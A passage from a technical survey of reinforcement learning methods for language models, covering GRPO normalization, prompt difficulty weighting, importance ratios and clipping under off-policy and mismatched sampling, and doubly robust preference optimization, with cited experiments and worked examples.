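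The standard deviation is also computed from the same rewards it divides, which can bias the advantages when the same response can earn different rewards. Suppose one forecast always scores 0.5, while a bolder one scores 0.6 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.48. In a group containing one of each, GRPO gives the higher scorer an advantage of 1 and the other −1. The bolder forecast therefore has an average advantage of 0.6, despite its lower average reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces overconfident predictions under GRPO to this kind of bias. In *AlphaBet* (2026), training GLM-4.5-Air without the division significantly improved the quality of its probability forecasts, with no significant difference in accuracy. Both papers score forecasts against outcomes, not with a reward model.

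### Nearly tied responses under a learned reward

A reward model that gives each response a fixed score can't cause that reversal, because a higher score always gets a higher normalized advantage. But the division removes information about how much better one response is. Under Bradley-Terry, a score lead of 2 means an 88% chance of winning, while a lead of 0.1 means only 52.5%. With two responses per group, both leads produce advantages of 1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes that normalization keeps only the sign of the difference in groups of two.

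Small differences in score are also the least reliable. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a learned reward as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise makes up 1% of the variance in a prompt's scores if the true quality of its responses has a standard deviation of 1, but 80% if that standard deviation is only 0.05. Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation multiplies the second prompt's scores by 8.9 and the first's by about 1, so the noisy prompt has as much influence as the informative one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for sampling noise, a lower bound on the gradient's variance that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

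If the reward model makes the same mistake every time it scores a response, larger groups cannot average this error away, and the policy can learn to exploit it. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this in image generation, where reward models give similar images nearly identical scores and dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences into an "illusory advantage". The problem is worse when the KL penalty is kept separate from the reward, because dividing the reward by a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same effect as weakening that prompt's penalty tenfold.

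Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the division with a learned reward. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, sampling eight responses to each and scoring their quality with the Athene reward model. Two of their three rewards multiplied this score by a measure of how much a response differed from the others to the same prompt. The table gives win rates with and without the division.

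| Reward | AlpacaEval 2: with | AlpacaEval 2: without | Arena-Hard creative writing: with | Arena-Hard creative writing: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality × difference in wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the division helped in five of the six comparisons. The Arena-Hard figures have error margins of about 3 to 4 points, and each figure seems to come from a single training run. In the same researchers' math experiments with pass-or-fail rewards, the division made little difference.

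The gains may not come from the prompt weights alone, because removing the division also changes the average size of the reward term relative to the KL penalty, which could help or hurt by itself. Dividing every advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch would remove the differences in weight between prompts while keeping the average scale similar.

A batch-wide scale did help in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trained recommendation models on rewards averaged over many people's choices. Dividing by the group's standard deviation could give a hit on an item that only one person out of 40 had named the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 had named. One run of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with this group scale diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. With a batch-wide scale the reward kept improving, although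 a 2-billion-parameter model did better with the group scale once the researchers controlled response length.

### Experiments on difficulty weighting

With verifiable rewards, the evidence on GRPO's division is weaker. Liu and colleagues removed it together with the division by response length, and called the result Dr. GRPO. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics this way, incorrect answers became much shorter, probably because the length weight penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Because both divisions were removed at once, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the prompt weight. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on grade-school mathematics reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs without either division, compared with 52.6%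 for standard GRPO. The average difference from standard GRPO is about 1 percentage point, and the two runs differ from each other by 1.5 points.

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared GRPO with several weights that deliberately favour hard prompts, including 1/p. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on arithmetic puzzles, of which it initially solved about 2.5%. Accuracy levelled off at about 74% both with GRPO and without prompt weights, but reached about 80% with the weights favouring hard prompts. The gain was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on grade-school mathematics.

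The benefit disappeared when the model was already competent. On harder mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Instruct model rose from 38% to between 53% and 56% under every weighting. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked reasoning also showed no clear difference between weightings. Heckel and colleagues attribute the contrast to the puzzles still having many hard but solvable prompts late in training, while the mathematics problems had almost none.

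Besides changing prompt weights, their method gives every response a negative advantage when all responses to a prompt fail, whereas GRPO gives them zero. Removing this feature from one of the weightings made training less stable and lowered accuracy, though that version still did better than GRPO. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 and 16 sampled responses, all-failure groups supply only about 4% of the average update, so their direct contribution to the average gradient probably doesn't explain the decline.

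In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of weighting depends on the model. They multiplied each advantage by a weight proportional to 1 − p, where p is the prompt's success rate, so that prompts with a success rate of one third had the most influence. All the models trained on programming problems with pass-or-fail tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

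| Model | Test | No prompt weight | Weight of 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 37.9 | 41.8 |
| CWM 32B | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 62.0 | 61.2 |
| CWM 32B | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 58.4 | 41.2 |

The larger model lost 17 points on mathematics, while its programming score barely changed. A prompt weight can evidently affect skills outside the training data, although this comparison uses one run per method and a test of only 30 problems. The training was also asynchronous, with some responses up to 30 updates old, so it was not strictly on-policy.

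Decugis and colleagues argue that no fixed weight suits a whole training run. Hard prompts are useful while the policy is still learning to solve them, but those that remain unsolved late in training are often faulty or too hard for the model. Their method, FADE, shifts the emphasis toward easier prompts as the average success rate rises, and gives failed responses more weight if the policy becomes too predictable. It reached 40.7% on the programming test with the smaller model and 63.1% with the larger one, both slightly above the best fixed weights.

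These difficulty weights do not carry over directly to a learned reward. Bradley-Terry scores are fixed only up to a constant for each prompt, so a low average score does not mean that the prompt is hard. A developer could instead estimate difficulty from how often the policy's responses beat a fixed reference response to the same prompt, since the constant cancels in that comparison. Heckel and colleagues and Decugis and colleagues used only pass-or-fail rewards, so their experiments do not show whether weighting prompts this way would help.

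## Ratios and clipping when the samples are out of date

Few training runs are strictly on-policy, even when developers describe them that way.

Generating text takes a lot of compute, so developers often split a batch of responses into smaller groups and update the policy after each group. Every update after the first uses responses from an earlier version of the policy. Large systems also generate and train at the same time on separate hardware. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that some coding tasks finish in minutes while others last hours or days, and that different parts of one response can come from different versions of the policy.

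Even with identical parameters, the program that samples responses and the program that computes gradients usually assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch. The two programs add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the order matter. In 4-bit arithmetic, for example, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, are especially sensitive to this because a tiny difference can change which subnetworks process the token.

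Most studies of these problems use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a math problem or puzzle, rather than reward models.

### Two ratios for one token

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of the software from the effect of the updates. Suppose the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.50. With the same parameters, the training program gives it 0.55, and after a few updates the training program gives it 0.66. The two ratios are

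mismatch ratio: k = 0.55/0.50 = 1.1

update ratio: ρ = 0.66/0.55 = 1.2.

Their product, 1.32, is the token's importance ratio between the policy in training and the policy that actually sampled it.

### What PPO clipping does to the weight

PPO clipping acts on the update ratio. For each token, PPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where A is the advantage, ε is often 0.2, and the clip function moves ρ to the nearest bound if it lies outside the range. The gradient of ρA is ρA · ∇log π, so ρ acts as a weight on the usual policy gradient. When the minimum selects the clipped term and ρ is outside the range, that term is constant and the gradient is zero. The table gives the resulting weight.

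| Advantage | ρ below 1 − ε | ρ within the range | ρ above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | ρ | ρ | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | ρ | ρ |

With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%. If its probability has fallen by 30%, its gradient has a weight of 0.7, so training can still raise it again.

Unlike truncation, PPO clipping does not limit the weight of a token with a negative advantage and a very large ratio. It also has no effect on the first update after sampling if the training program computes both probabilities in ρ, because ρ is then exactly 1.

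### How clipping turns noise into bias

The weight depends on the sign of the advantage, which is a problem when advantage estimates are noisy. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) considers a token whose ratio is above the upper bound and whose true advantage is zero, but whose estimated advantage is s or −s with equal probability.

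Suppose a token's advantage estimate is equally likely to be s or −s. Without clipping, the estimates average zero and have a variance of s². When the token's ratio is above the upper bound, clipping replaces s with 0 but keeps −s, so the average becomes −s/2 and the variance falls to s²/4. The noise now lowers the token's probability on average. Below the lower bound, the average is s/2, so the noise raises the probability. Both effects push the policy back toward its old version, more strongly when the advantages are noisier.

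In this example, clipping gives a lower mean squared error with one or two samples of the token, the same error with three, and a higher error with four or more. Clipping can also reverse the direction of learning. If the true advantage is 0.2 and the noise is plus or minus 1, the average after clipping is −0.4.

Label-dependent weights bias an offline loss in the same way.

This noise remains even when the reward is exact, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. A token's advantage therefore also depends on the tokens sampled after it.

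### What happens without clipping

Clipping introduces bias, but removing it can be much worse. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares gradients from off-policy GRPO with and without clipping. Removing clipping made the gradient about 202 times as long and rotated its dominant directions by an average of 50.7 degrees. CISPO, which limits the ratio but keeps every token's gradient, produced a gradient about 33 times as long as the clipped one.

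The clipped gradient was almost the same length as the on-policy gradient, but their dominant directions differed by an average of 47.4 degrees. Clipping probably does not explain all of this difference, since the policy also changes between off-policy updates.

A fixed clipping range restricts unlikely tokens the most. After a small update, the variance of a token's ratio is roughly proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the token's probability, so the ratio's standard deviation is about nine times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9. The paper's method, ACPO, groups tokens by probability and widens the range for groups whose ratios vary more.

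DAPO is a variant of GRPO whose upper bound is farther from 1 than its lower bound. After training with two updates per batch, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.9% on six mathematics benchmarks with ACPO and 38.7% with DAPO. With 16 updates per batch, the averages were 38.7% and 36.0%. CISPO's results depended on the task. When the number of updates rose from 2 to 16, its score on arithmetic puzzles fell from 74.3% to 55.1%, while DAPO's rose from 73.3% to 74.4%. On the mathematics benchmarks, CISPO's and DAPO's scores fell by similar amounts.

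### Correcting tokens or whole responses

A token's importance ratio corrects for the difference between the current and old policies' probabilities of that token, given the text before it. It doesn't correct for differences in the probability of the preceding or following text. The gradient therefore treats each token as the current policy's choice within a response that the old policy otherwise wrote. Multiplying all the token ratios corrects for the whole response, but gives a gradient estimate with much higher variance.

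Developers limit either kind of ratio by truncation or by masking, which gives a weight of zero to anything above the cap C.

| Ratio | Limit | Weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Truncated | min(ratio, C) | Surrounding text follows the old policy; tokens above the cap count too little |
| Token | Masked | ratio up to C, then 0 | Surrounding text follows the old policy; tokens above the cap do not count |
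| Whole response | Truncated | min(product, C) | Responses above the cap count too little |
| Whole response | Masked | product up to C, then 0 | Responses above the cap do not count |

In the earlier example of five responses, truncation at 2 lowered the estimated reward from 0.60 to 0.40. Masking at 2 would lower it to zero, because it would discard the only rewarded response. Masking makes more sense when a very large ratio probably comes from a numerical fault, while truncation is better when the ratio reflects something the policy has learned to prefer.

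*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead clips according to the cumulative ratio of all tokens up to the current one. This beat GSPO by 6.50 percentage points in strongly off-policy training of a mixture-of-experts model.

Bai and colleagues prove that the bias of token ratios does not change where training ends if the objective has a KL penalty relative to a fixed reference. Each token's coefficient is the reward minus the penalty for that token and all later ones. At the optimum, the coefficient is the same for every continuation of a given text. Weighted by the token ratio, ∇log π averages zero over the next token, so its product with this constant does too, whichever policy wrote the surrounding text. This argument applies the residual test at each position in a response.

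The proof assumes exact averages, a behaviour policy that covers all possible responses, and a policy that can adjust each next-token distribution separately. The practical method, Proximal KL, limits the size of each penalty term and sometimes counts only a fixed number of later tokens, so the guarantee does not fully apply to it.

The method tested by Bai and colleagues still gave higher average accuracy than GRPO in all seven off-policy comparisons, by up to 2.58 percentage points, on Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. On-policy, the two methods performed about equally well. In another test, the researchers refreshed the sampling policy only once every 64 updates. Accuracy fell sharply at 8 and 32 billion parameters with CISPO and with token ratios that had neither clipping nor a KL penalty. GRPO avoided these falls but learned more slowly than Proximal KL. At 8 billion parameters,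 it took about 640 updates to reach 50% training accuracy, while Proximal KL took about 200.

### How much harm a numerical mismatch can do

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the sampling software. The researchers wrote a sampling program, VeXact, whose probabilities exactly match those of the training program. They then trained the same models with VeXact and with vLLM, a standard sampling program, using each batch for a single update.

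With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on a separate mathematics test from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving, reaching 0.753 in training and 0.534 on the test. Mismatch alone can therefore make training collapse, even when the average difference in token probabilities is small.

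When PPO makes several updates per batch, the developer has to choose which old probability to use. Recomputing it in the training program leaves the mismatch ratio k out of the loss. Using the probability that the sampler recorded combines k with the policy ratio ρ into kρ, so a mismatch can trigger clipping before the policy has changed. For example, if k is 1.3 and ρ is 1, the product already exceeds an upper bound of 1.2.

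GRPO training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model was unstable with both recomputed and recorded probabilities. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4, while with VeXact it stayed around 0.93. The best correction with vLLM closely followed the VeXact run. It truncated each token's mismatch ratio and rejected responses whose total mismatch was too large.

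In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had less success with corrections. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one update per batch, and it collapsed at around step 300. Switching to a more precise 16-bit number format did not prevent the collapse. Most corrections only delayed it and often made it more complete. The only correction that prevented it was truncating the token ratios.

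Cutting the learning rate to a tenth greatly reduced the mismatch but slowed learning. The proposed schedule therefore halves the learning rate at fixed intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. Each interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before the average response length suddenly rises. The schedule stabilized models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and combining it with truncation improved accuracy further. The factor of 1.8 comes from only three intervals for each of these two models, so other models may need a different value.

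A simple expansion of the objective partly explains why smaller steps help. For small steps, halving the learning rate halves the expected progress but quarters the loss caused by noise. The main effect of bias shrinks only in proportion to the progress, so smaller steps do not correct it. Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gradient error caused by mismatch. This bound grows with the square of response length, which fits their use of a sudden rise in length as a warning sign.

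### A cap that depends on the token's probability

A fixed cap on the mismatch ratio treats likely and unlikely tokens very differently. Yu and colleagues rewrite the ratio as

k = p + (1 − p) · d,

where p is the training program's probability for the token and d is the token's odds in the training program divided by its odds in the sampling program. They found that the spread of d hardly depends on p. A cap of 2 on k limits a token with p = 0.1 once d exceeds about 2.1, but it doesn't limit a token with p = 0.99 until d exceeds 101.

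Their method, calibrated importance sampling, caps d instead. The corresponding cap on k is

1 + λ(1 − p).

With the default of λ = 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with p = 0.1 and 1.023 for one with p = 0.99. The method stops lowering the cap for almost certain tokens so that it does not respond to rounding errors in the stored probabilities.

The researchers trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent, over three seeds.

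| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Full token ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Token ratio, truncated | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Token ratio, masked | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| Whole-response ratio, truncated | 32.28 | 35.95 | 68.99 |
| Whole-response ratio, masked | 31.15 | 36.10 | 68.68 |
| Calibrated | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

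The calibrated ratios did best on all three models, but their lead over the best alternative was only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, which is similar to the variation between seeds. Masking token ratios beat truncating them on two of the models, whereas in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, truncation prevented collapse but masking did not. Which works better may depend on the model and the size of the mismatch.

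Small weights were necessary. When Yu and colleagues also raised every weight to at least (1 + p)/2, the Qwen1.5 model's accuracy fell from 34.78% to 6.01%, below the 28.93% it had before training. Weights below 1 contributed only 0.04% of the variance, so raising them barely improved stability, and it removed the correction for tokens that the sampling program produces too often.

### Removing drift with score centering

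Marek and Ryabinin trace much of the instability to one part of the gradient. Suppose the training program gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, but the sampling program produces the first 60% of the time. Let one parameter raise the log-odds of the first token, so that ∇log π is 0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. If every response earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn. But the average gradient is

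0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1,

so training makes the first token more likely. The developer then copies the new parameters to the sampling program, which again produces the first token too often. The policy keeps moving without ever closing the gap.

Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. At each position, it equals the expected reward multiplied by the average of ∇log π under the sampler. Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage can still be positive after a promising start to an answer and negative after a mistake.

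In this example, the exact token ratios of 0.83 and 1.25 reduce the drift to zero. Truncating the ratios at 1 leaves a drift of 0.05. This may help explain why a fixed cap of 1 reduced accuracy to 8.75% in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

Score centering subtracts the drift directly, without using a ratio. It replaces ∇log π with

∇log π − (average of ∇log π over the sampler's next-token probabilities).

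Storing only the sampler's 128 highest token probabilities at each position worked as well as storing the full distribution. Score centering is only a partial correction, because the remaining gradient still measures how rewards vary with tokens under the sampler's distribution.

One experiment created mismatches between the sampler and the trained model by storing the sampler's numbers at progressively lower precision. In the mildest case, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 58% training accuracy with no correction. In the middle case, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and token-level truncation 51%. In the most severe case, score centering reached 30%, truncation 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. The mismatches were made unusually severe because the best methods were hard to tell apart in short runs with mild ones.

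When the researchers updated the sampler of a 0.6-billion-parameter model only every 64 steps, combining score centering with truncated or masked ratios worked best. PPO clipping also avoided collapse in this test, although it collapsed when the sampler used low precision, so a method that handles one of these problems may not handle the other.

### Why stale bad responses are dangerous

Suppose a bad response had a probability of 0.2 when the data were generated, and training has since reduced it to 0.001. Fresh sampling would now produce it once in a thousand responses, so training would rarely lower it again. But it still makes up a fifth of the old data, and each time it appears, training lowers its log-probability further, with no lower limit.

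Good responses don't have this problem. Their log-probability cannot rise above zero, and its gradient shrinks as they become almost certain.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected policy gradient on old data can increase its objective without limit by driving a bad response's probability toward zero, which can eventually make the model's output degenerate. Fresh sampling protects against this, and the importance ratio, 0.001/0.2 = 0.005 in the example, restores that protection when the data is old.

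In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training on a fixed dataset was stable only when rewards were 1 for success and 0 for failure, and so never negative. With repeated sampling and a slight mismatch, however, these rewards were the least stable of the three types tested, and group-centred rewards were the most stable. Negative rewards are therefore not always harmful, but they need either fresh samples or a weight that falls as the response becomes less likely.

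### Treating good and bad responses differently

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) gives good responses a weight of 1 and bad responses a weight of min(w, 1), where w is the importance ratio for the whole response. The table compares TOPR with other methods, including PPO clipping applied to the same ratio with ε = 0.2.

| Method | Good, w = 0.01 | Good, w = 5 | Bad, w = 0.01 | Bad, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
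| No correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good responses only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full ratio | 0.01 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Truncated at 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| PPO clipping | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

TOPR keeps learning from good responses that the policy rarely produces, whereas the full ratio gives them almost no weight. TOPR also stops pushing down bad responses once they have become unlikely. No weight exceeds 1, which limits the variance. However, the method is biased because it counts good responses by how often they appear in the old data rather than how often the current policy would produce them.

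Le Roux and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on grade-school math without resampling. As the policy moved away from the data, the uncorrected gradient substantially lowered accuracy, and PPO stopped improving. DPO did better than both but remained well below TOPR.

With old data, subtracting a baseline such as the average reward changes what the policy learns as well as the variance of the gradient. Le Roux and colleagues show that in the uncorrected off-policy gradient, a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the behaviour policy and a negative one pulls it closer.

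Rejected responses in offline DPO resemble these stale bad responses, because they stay in the dataset however unlikely they become. In the earlier comparison with IS-DPO, DPO's built-in factor was still 0.45 after the rejected response's log-probability had fallen by 30. After the same fall, TOPR would weight a bad response by e^(−30). This difference may help explain why weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full WPO weight, although a one-sided weight also changes the reward that DPO fits.

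### What carries over to learned rewards

The ratios don't depend on where the reward comes from. Using a reward model doesn't change the sampling program's errors, the age of the responses or the variance of long products of ratios. Drift depends only on the expected reward at each position and on the mismatch, so it should also occur with a learned reward.

These problems may differ in severity between chat and mathematical reasoning. Chat responses are often shorter, so less mismatch should accumulate. RLHF also usually includes a KL penalty relative to the initial model, which most of these experiments left out. The penalty could slow a collapse, but it would not remove the bias in the rest of the gradient.

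Clipping still turns random variation in the advantage into a bias toward the old policy. None of these ratios corrects systematic errors in the reward model.

TOPR needs more care with graded rewards, because the baseline determines which responses count as good. In the earlier example of three equally likely responses with rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0, the first two have positive advantages of 0.267 and 0.367. If a tabular policy trains on this fixed data until it converges, TOPR gives them probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58, although the second response is better. If the developer then samples again and recomputes the baseline, the average rises to 0.958, so the first response has a negative advantage and another round of training removes it. With pass-or-fail rewards, all correct responses have the same reward, so the proportions among them do not affect the average.

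A falling training reward is also a less reliable sign of collapse when the reward comes from a reward model. When a program checks the answers, a collapse lowers the measured accuracy, but a reward model can keep giving high scores while the responses get worse. Developers should therefore track the two ratios separately and have independent judges compare samples from the software that users will run.

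## Doubly robust estimation: combining a preference model with importance weights

Suppose a developer wants to know how often judges would prefer a new policy's responses to the old policy's, but has labels only for pairs that the old policy generated. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare three estimates of this win rate, then train a policy to maximize one of them. They are a different team from Xu, Ye and Ruan, who proved the earlier result on fading weights.

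### Three estimates of a win rate

The direct method uses a fitted preference model. The developer samples responses from the new policy, pairs each with an old response from the data, and averages the model's predicted probabilities that the new response wins. The new responses need no human labels, but any error in the model's predictions carries over into the estimate.

Importance sampling uses the recorded verdicts instead. Let w(y) be the importance ratio, the probability of response y under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The estimate is half the average of w(y) over the winning responses. If the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the estimate is correctly 0.5. This method needs no preference model, but a few very large ratios can dominate the estimate.

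Reinforcement learning on a learned reward works like the direct method, because a fitted model scores the policy's own responses. Offline training with importance ratios resembles importance sampling, because it uses only recorded preference judgments. The first approach is therefore prone to model error and the second to high variance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same contrast in reinforcement learning generally.

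The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the reweighted verdicts only to correct it. For each pair it computes

½[p(π, y₁) + p(π, y₂)] + ½[w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · [z − p(y₁, y₂)],

and then averages over the dataset. Here p(y₁, y₂) is the model's predicted chance that y₁ beats y₂, and p(π, y) is its predicted chance that a response from the new policy beats y. The verdict z is 1 if y₁ won and 0 if it lost. The first part is the direct method. The second multiplies the model's residual by a difference in ratios, which estimates the model's average error on the new policy's responses.

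Suppose the old policy picks responses A and B equally often, the new policy picks A 90% of the time, and judges prefer A to B 70% of the time. If we compare one response from each policy, the new policy picks A and the old policy picks B in 45% of comparisons, the reverse happens in 5%, and both pick the same response in the remaining 50%. Counting those ties as half a win, the new policy's true win rate is 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.58.

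A model that always predicts 0.5 gives a direct estimate of 0.50. The importance ratios are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. When a pair contains one of each, with A listed first, the residual averages 0.2, so the correction averages ½ × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.16. The average correction is the same when B is listed first. Half of all pairs are mixed, and the correction is zero for the rest, so the overall correction is 0.08. Adding it to the direct estimate gives the correct value, 0.58.

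The next table adds a second mistake, in which the developer believes that the old policy picked A 80% of the time.

| Preference model | Assumed old policy | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct (50/50) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Always 0.5 | Correct (50/50) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Correct | Wrong (80/20) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Always 0.5 | Wrong (80/20) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

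### Why one correct model is enough

If the preference model is correct, its residual averages to zero for every pair. As in the residual test, multiplying the residual by wrong ratios still gives an average of zero, so the estimate has the same expected value as the direct method with a correct model.

If the ratios are correct but the model is wrong, let e(y₁, y₂) be the true winning probability minus the predicted one. The correction then averages

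½[w(y₁) · e(y₁, y₂) − w(y₂) · e(y₁, y₂)].

If the model's predictions for the two orders of a pair sum to one, swapping the responses flips the sign of the error, so the second product, with its minus sign, equals w(y₂) · e(y₂, y₁). By the importance-sampling identity, each product averages to the model's average error when one response comes from the new policy and the other from the old. Half the sum of these two averages is exactly the error in the direct estimate, so the correction cancels it.

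If the importance ratios and the preference model are both wrong, the remaining bias is the average of the product of their errors, so it is much smaller than either error when both are small.

This argument assumes the preference model is fixed in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that a model fitted to the data needs sample splitting, which means fitting it on one part of the data and computing the residuals on another. Otherwise, a model that has memorized its training labels has residuals near zero, and the correction disappears even if the model is wrong on all other data.

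### How much variance the combination removes

In the example with correct ratios, importance sampling has a variance of 0.154 per pair. The doubly robust estimate has a variance of 0.072 with the correct preference model, and 0.074 even with the model that always predicts 0.5. Much of the reduction comes from pairs of identical responses. Their ratios are equal, so they add no noise to the correction, whereas under importance sampling each contributes either 0.9 or 0.1.

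Xu and colleagues prove that no well-behaved estimator can do better in large samples without knowing more about the judges' preferences. This limit, the semiparametric efficiency bound, is 0.072/n in the example, where n is the number of pairs. The estimator approaches the bound if the errors in the preference model and in the old policy's probabilities both shrink toward zero and their product shrinks faster than 1/√n. Neither error has to shrink that fast by itself. If both are proportional to n^(−0.3), for example, their product is proportional to n^(−0.6), which is fast enough.

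The result also requires the importance ratios to have a fixed upper limit, which can be enormous for long responses.

### Training a policy with the estimator

Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) trains the policy to maximize the estimated win rate minus a KL penalty. At the population level, IPO has the same objective. In the DRPO paper, the reference policy is both the model that generated the pairs and the policy from which the KL penalty measures divergence.

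The gradient has two parts besides the penalty. One is an ordinary policy gradient on fresh responses, with the predicted chance of beating a response in the dataset as the reward. The other uses the labelled pairs:

½[z − p(y₁, y₂)] · [w(y₁) ∇ log π(y₁|x) − w(y₂) ∇ log π(y₂|x)].

This resembles the DPO gradient, but DPO computes its residual from the policy's own implicit rewards, which change as the policy learns. DRPO's residual comes from a fixed model, so only the ratios change during training. A rejected response loses influence as the policy stops producing it, much as in TOPR, while a chosen response gains influence as it becomes more likely.

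Xu and colleagues change the method in several ways to make training practical, and each change weakens the link to the theory.

They clip the whole-response ratio to between 0.04 and 2.5. If the preference model is correct, clipping adds no bias. If it is wrong, the estimate can be biased even when the old policy's probabilities are correct. Suppose the old policy picks A 20% of the time, so the true win rate of the new policy is 0.64. Without clipping, the correction raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.64. But A's ratio is 4.5, and clipping it to 2.5 raises the estimate only to 0.58.

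They also treat the clipped ratio w as a constant when computing the gradient. This gives the exact gradient only when the ratio is within the clipping limits, because there w ∇ log π equals ∇w.

The direct part should average over every response the new policy might give, but in practice DRPO samples three per prompt for summarization and two for dialogue. Sampling adds noise that the efficiency result leaves out, and it requires DRPO to generate text throughout training, as PPO does.

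DRPO adds the K3 estimate of the KL penalty directly to the loss, so the penalty's gradient is biased in the same way as GRPO's.

### The error bounds for DRPO, PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues also bound how far each method's policy falls short of the best possible average reward. They assume that preferences follow Bradley-Terry and that the policy class contains the best policy. Leaving out the terms for sampling error and the KL penalty, the bounds depend on

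- the reward model's error for PPO
- the error in the reference policy for DPO
- the product of the two errors for DRPO.

DRPO's error bound includes the product of the reward error and the reference error, multiplied by M, the largest importance ratio. PPO's bound includes the reward error multiplied by √M. DRPO's term is therefore smaller only if the reference error is below roughly 1/√M, which is 1% when M is 10,000. If both errors are 0.1, the product is 0.01, but DRPO's term is still larger than PPO's at that ratio. M also multiplies DRPO's sampling error but not PPO's.

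The bound for DPO can also be too pessimistic. With enough Bradley-Terry data and a policy that can represent any distribution, DPO recovers the true reward differences whichever reference appears in its loss. A wrong reference then changes the distribution that DPO tilts toward high rewards, and this change matters less as β falls. However, Xu and colleagues argue that in some settings a fixed error in the reference does leave DPO with a fixed shortfall.

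### What the DRPO experiments found

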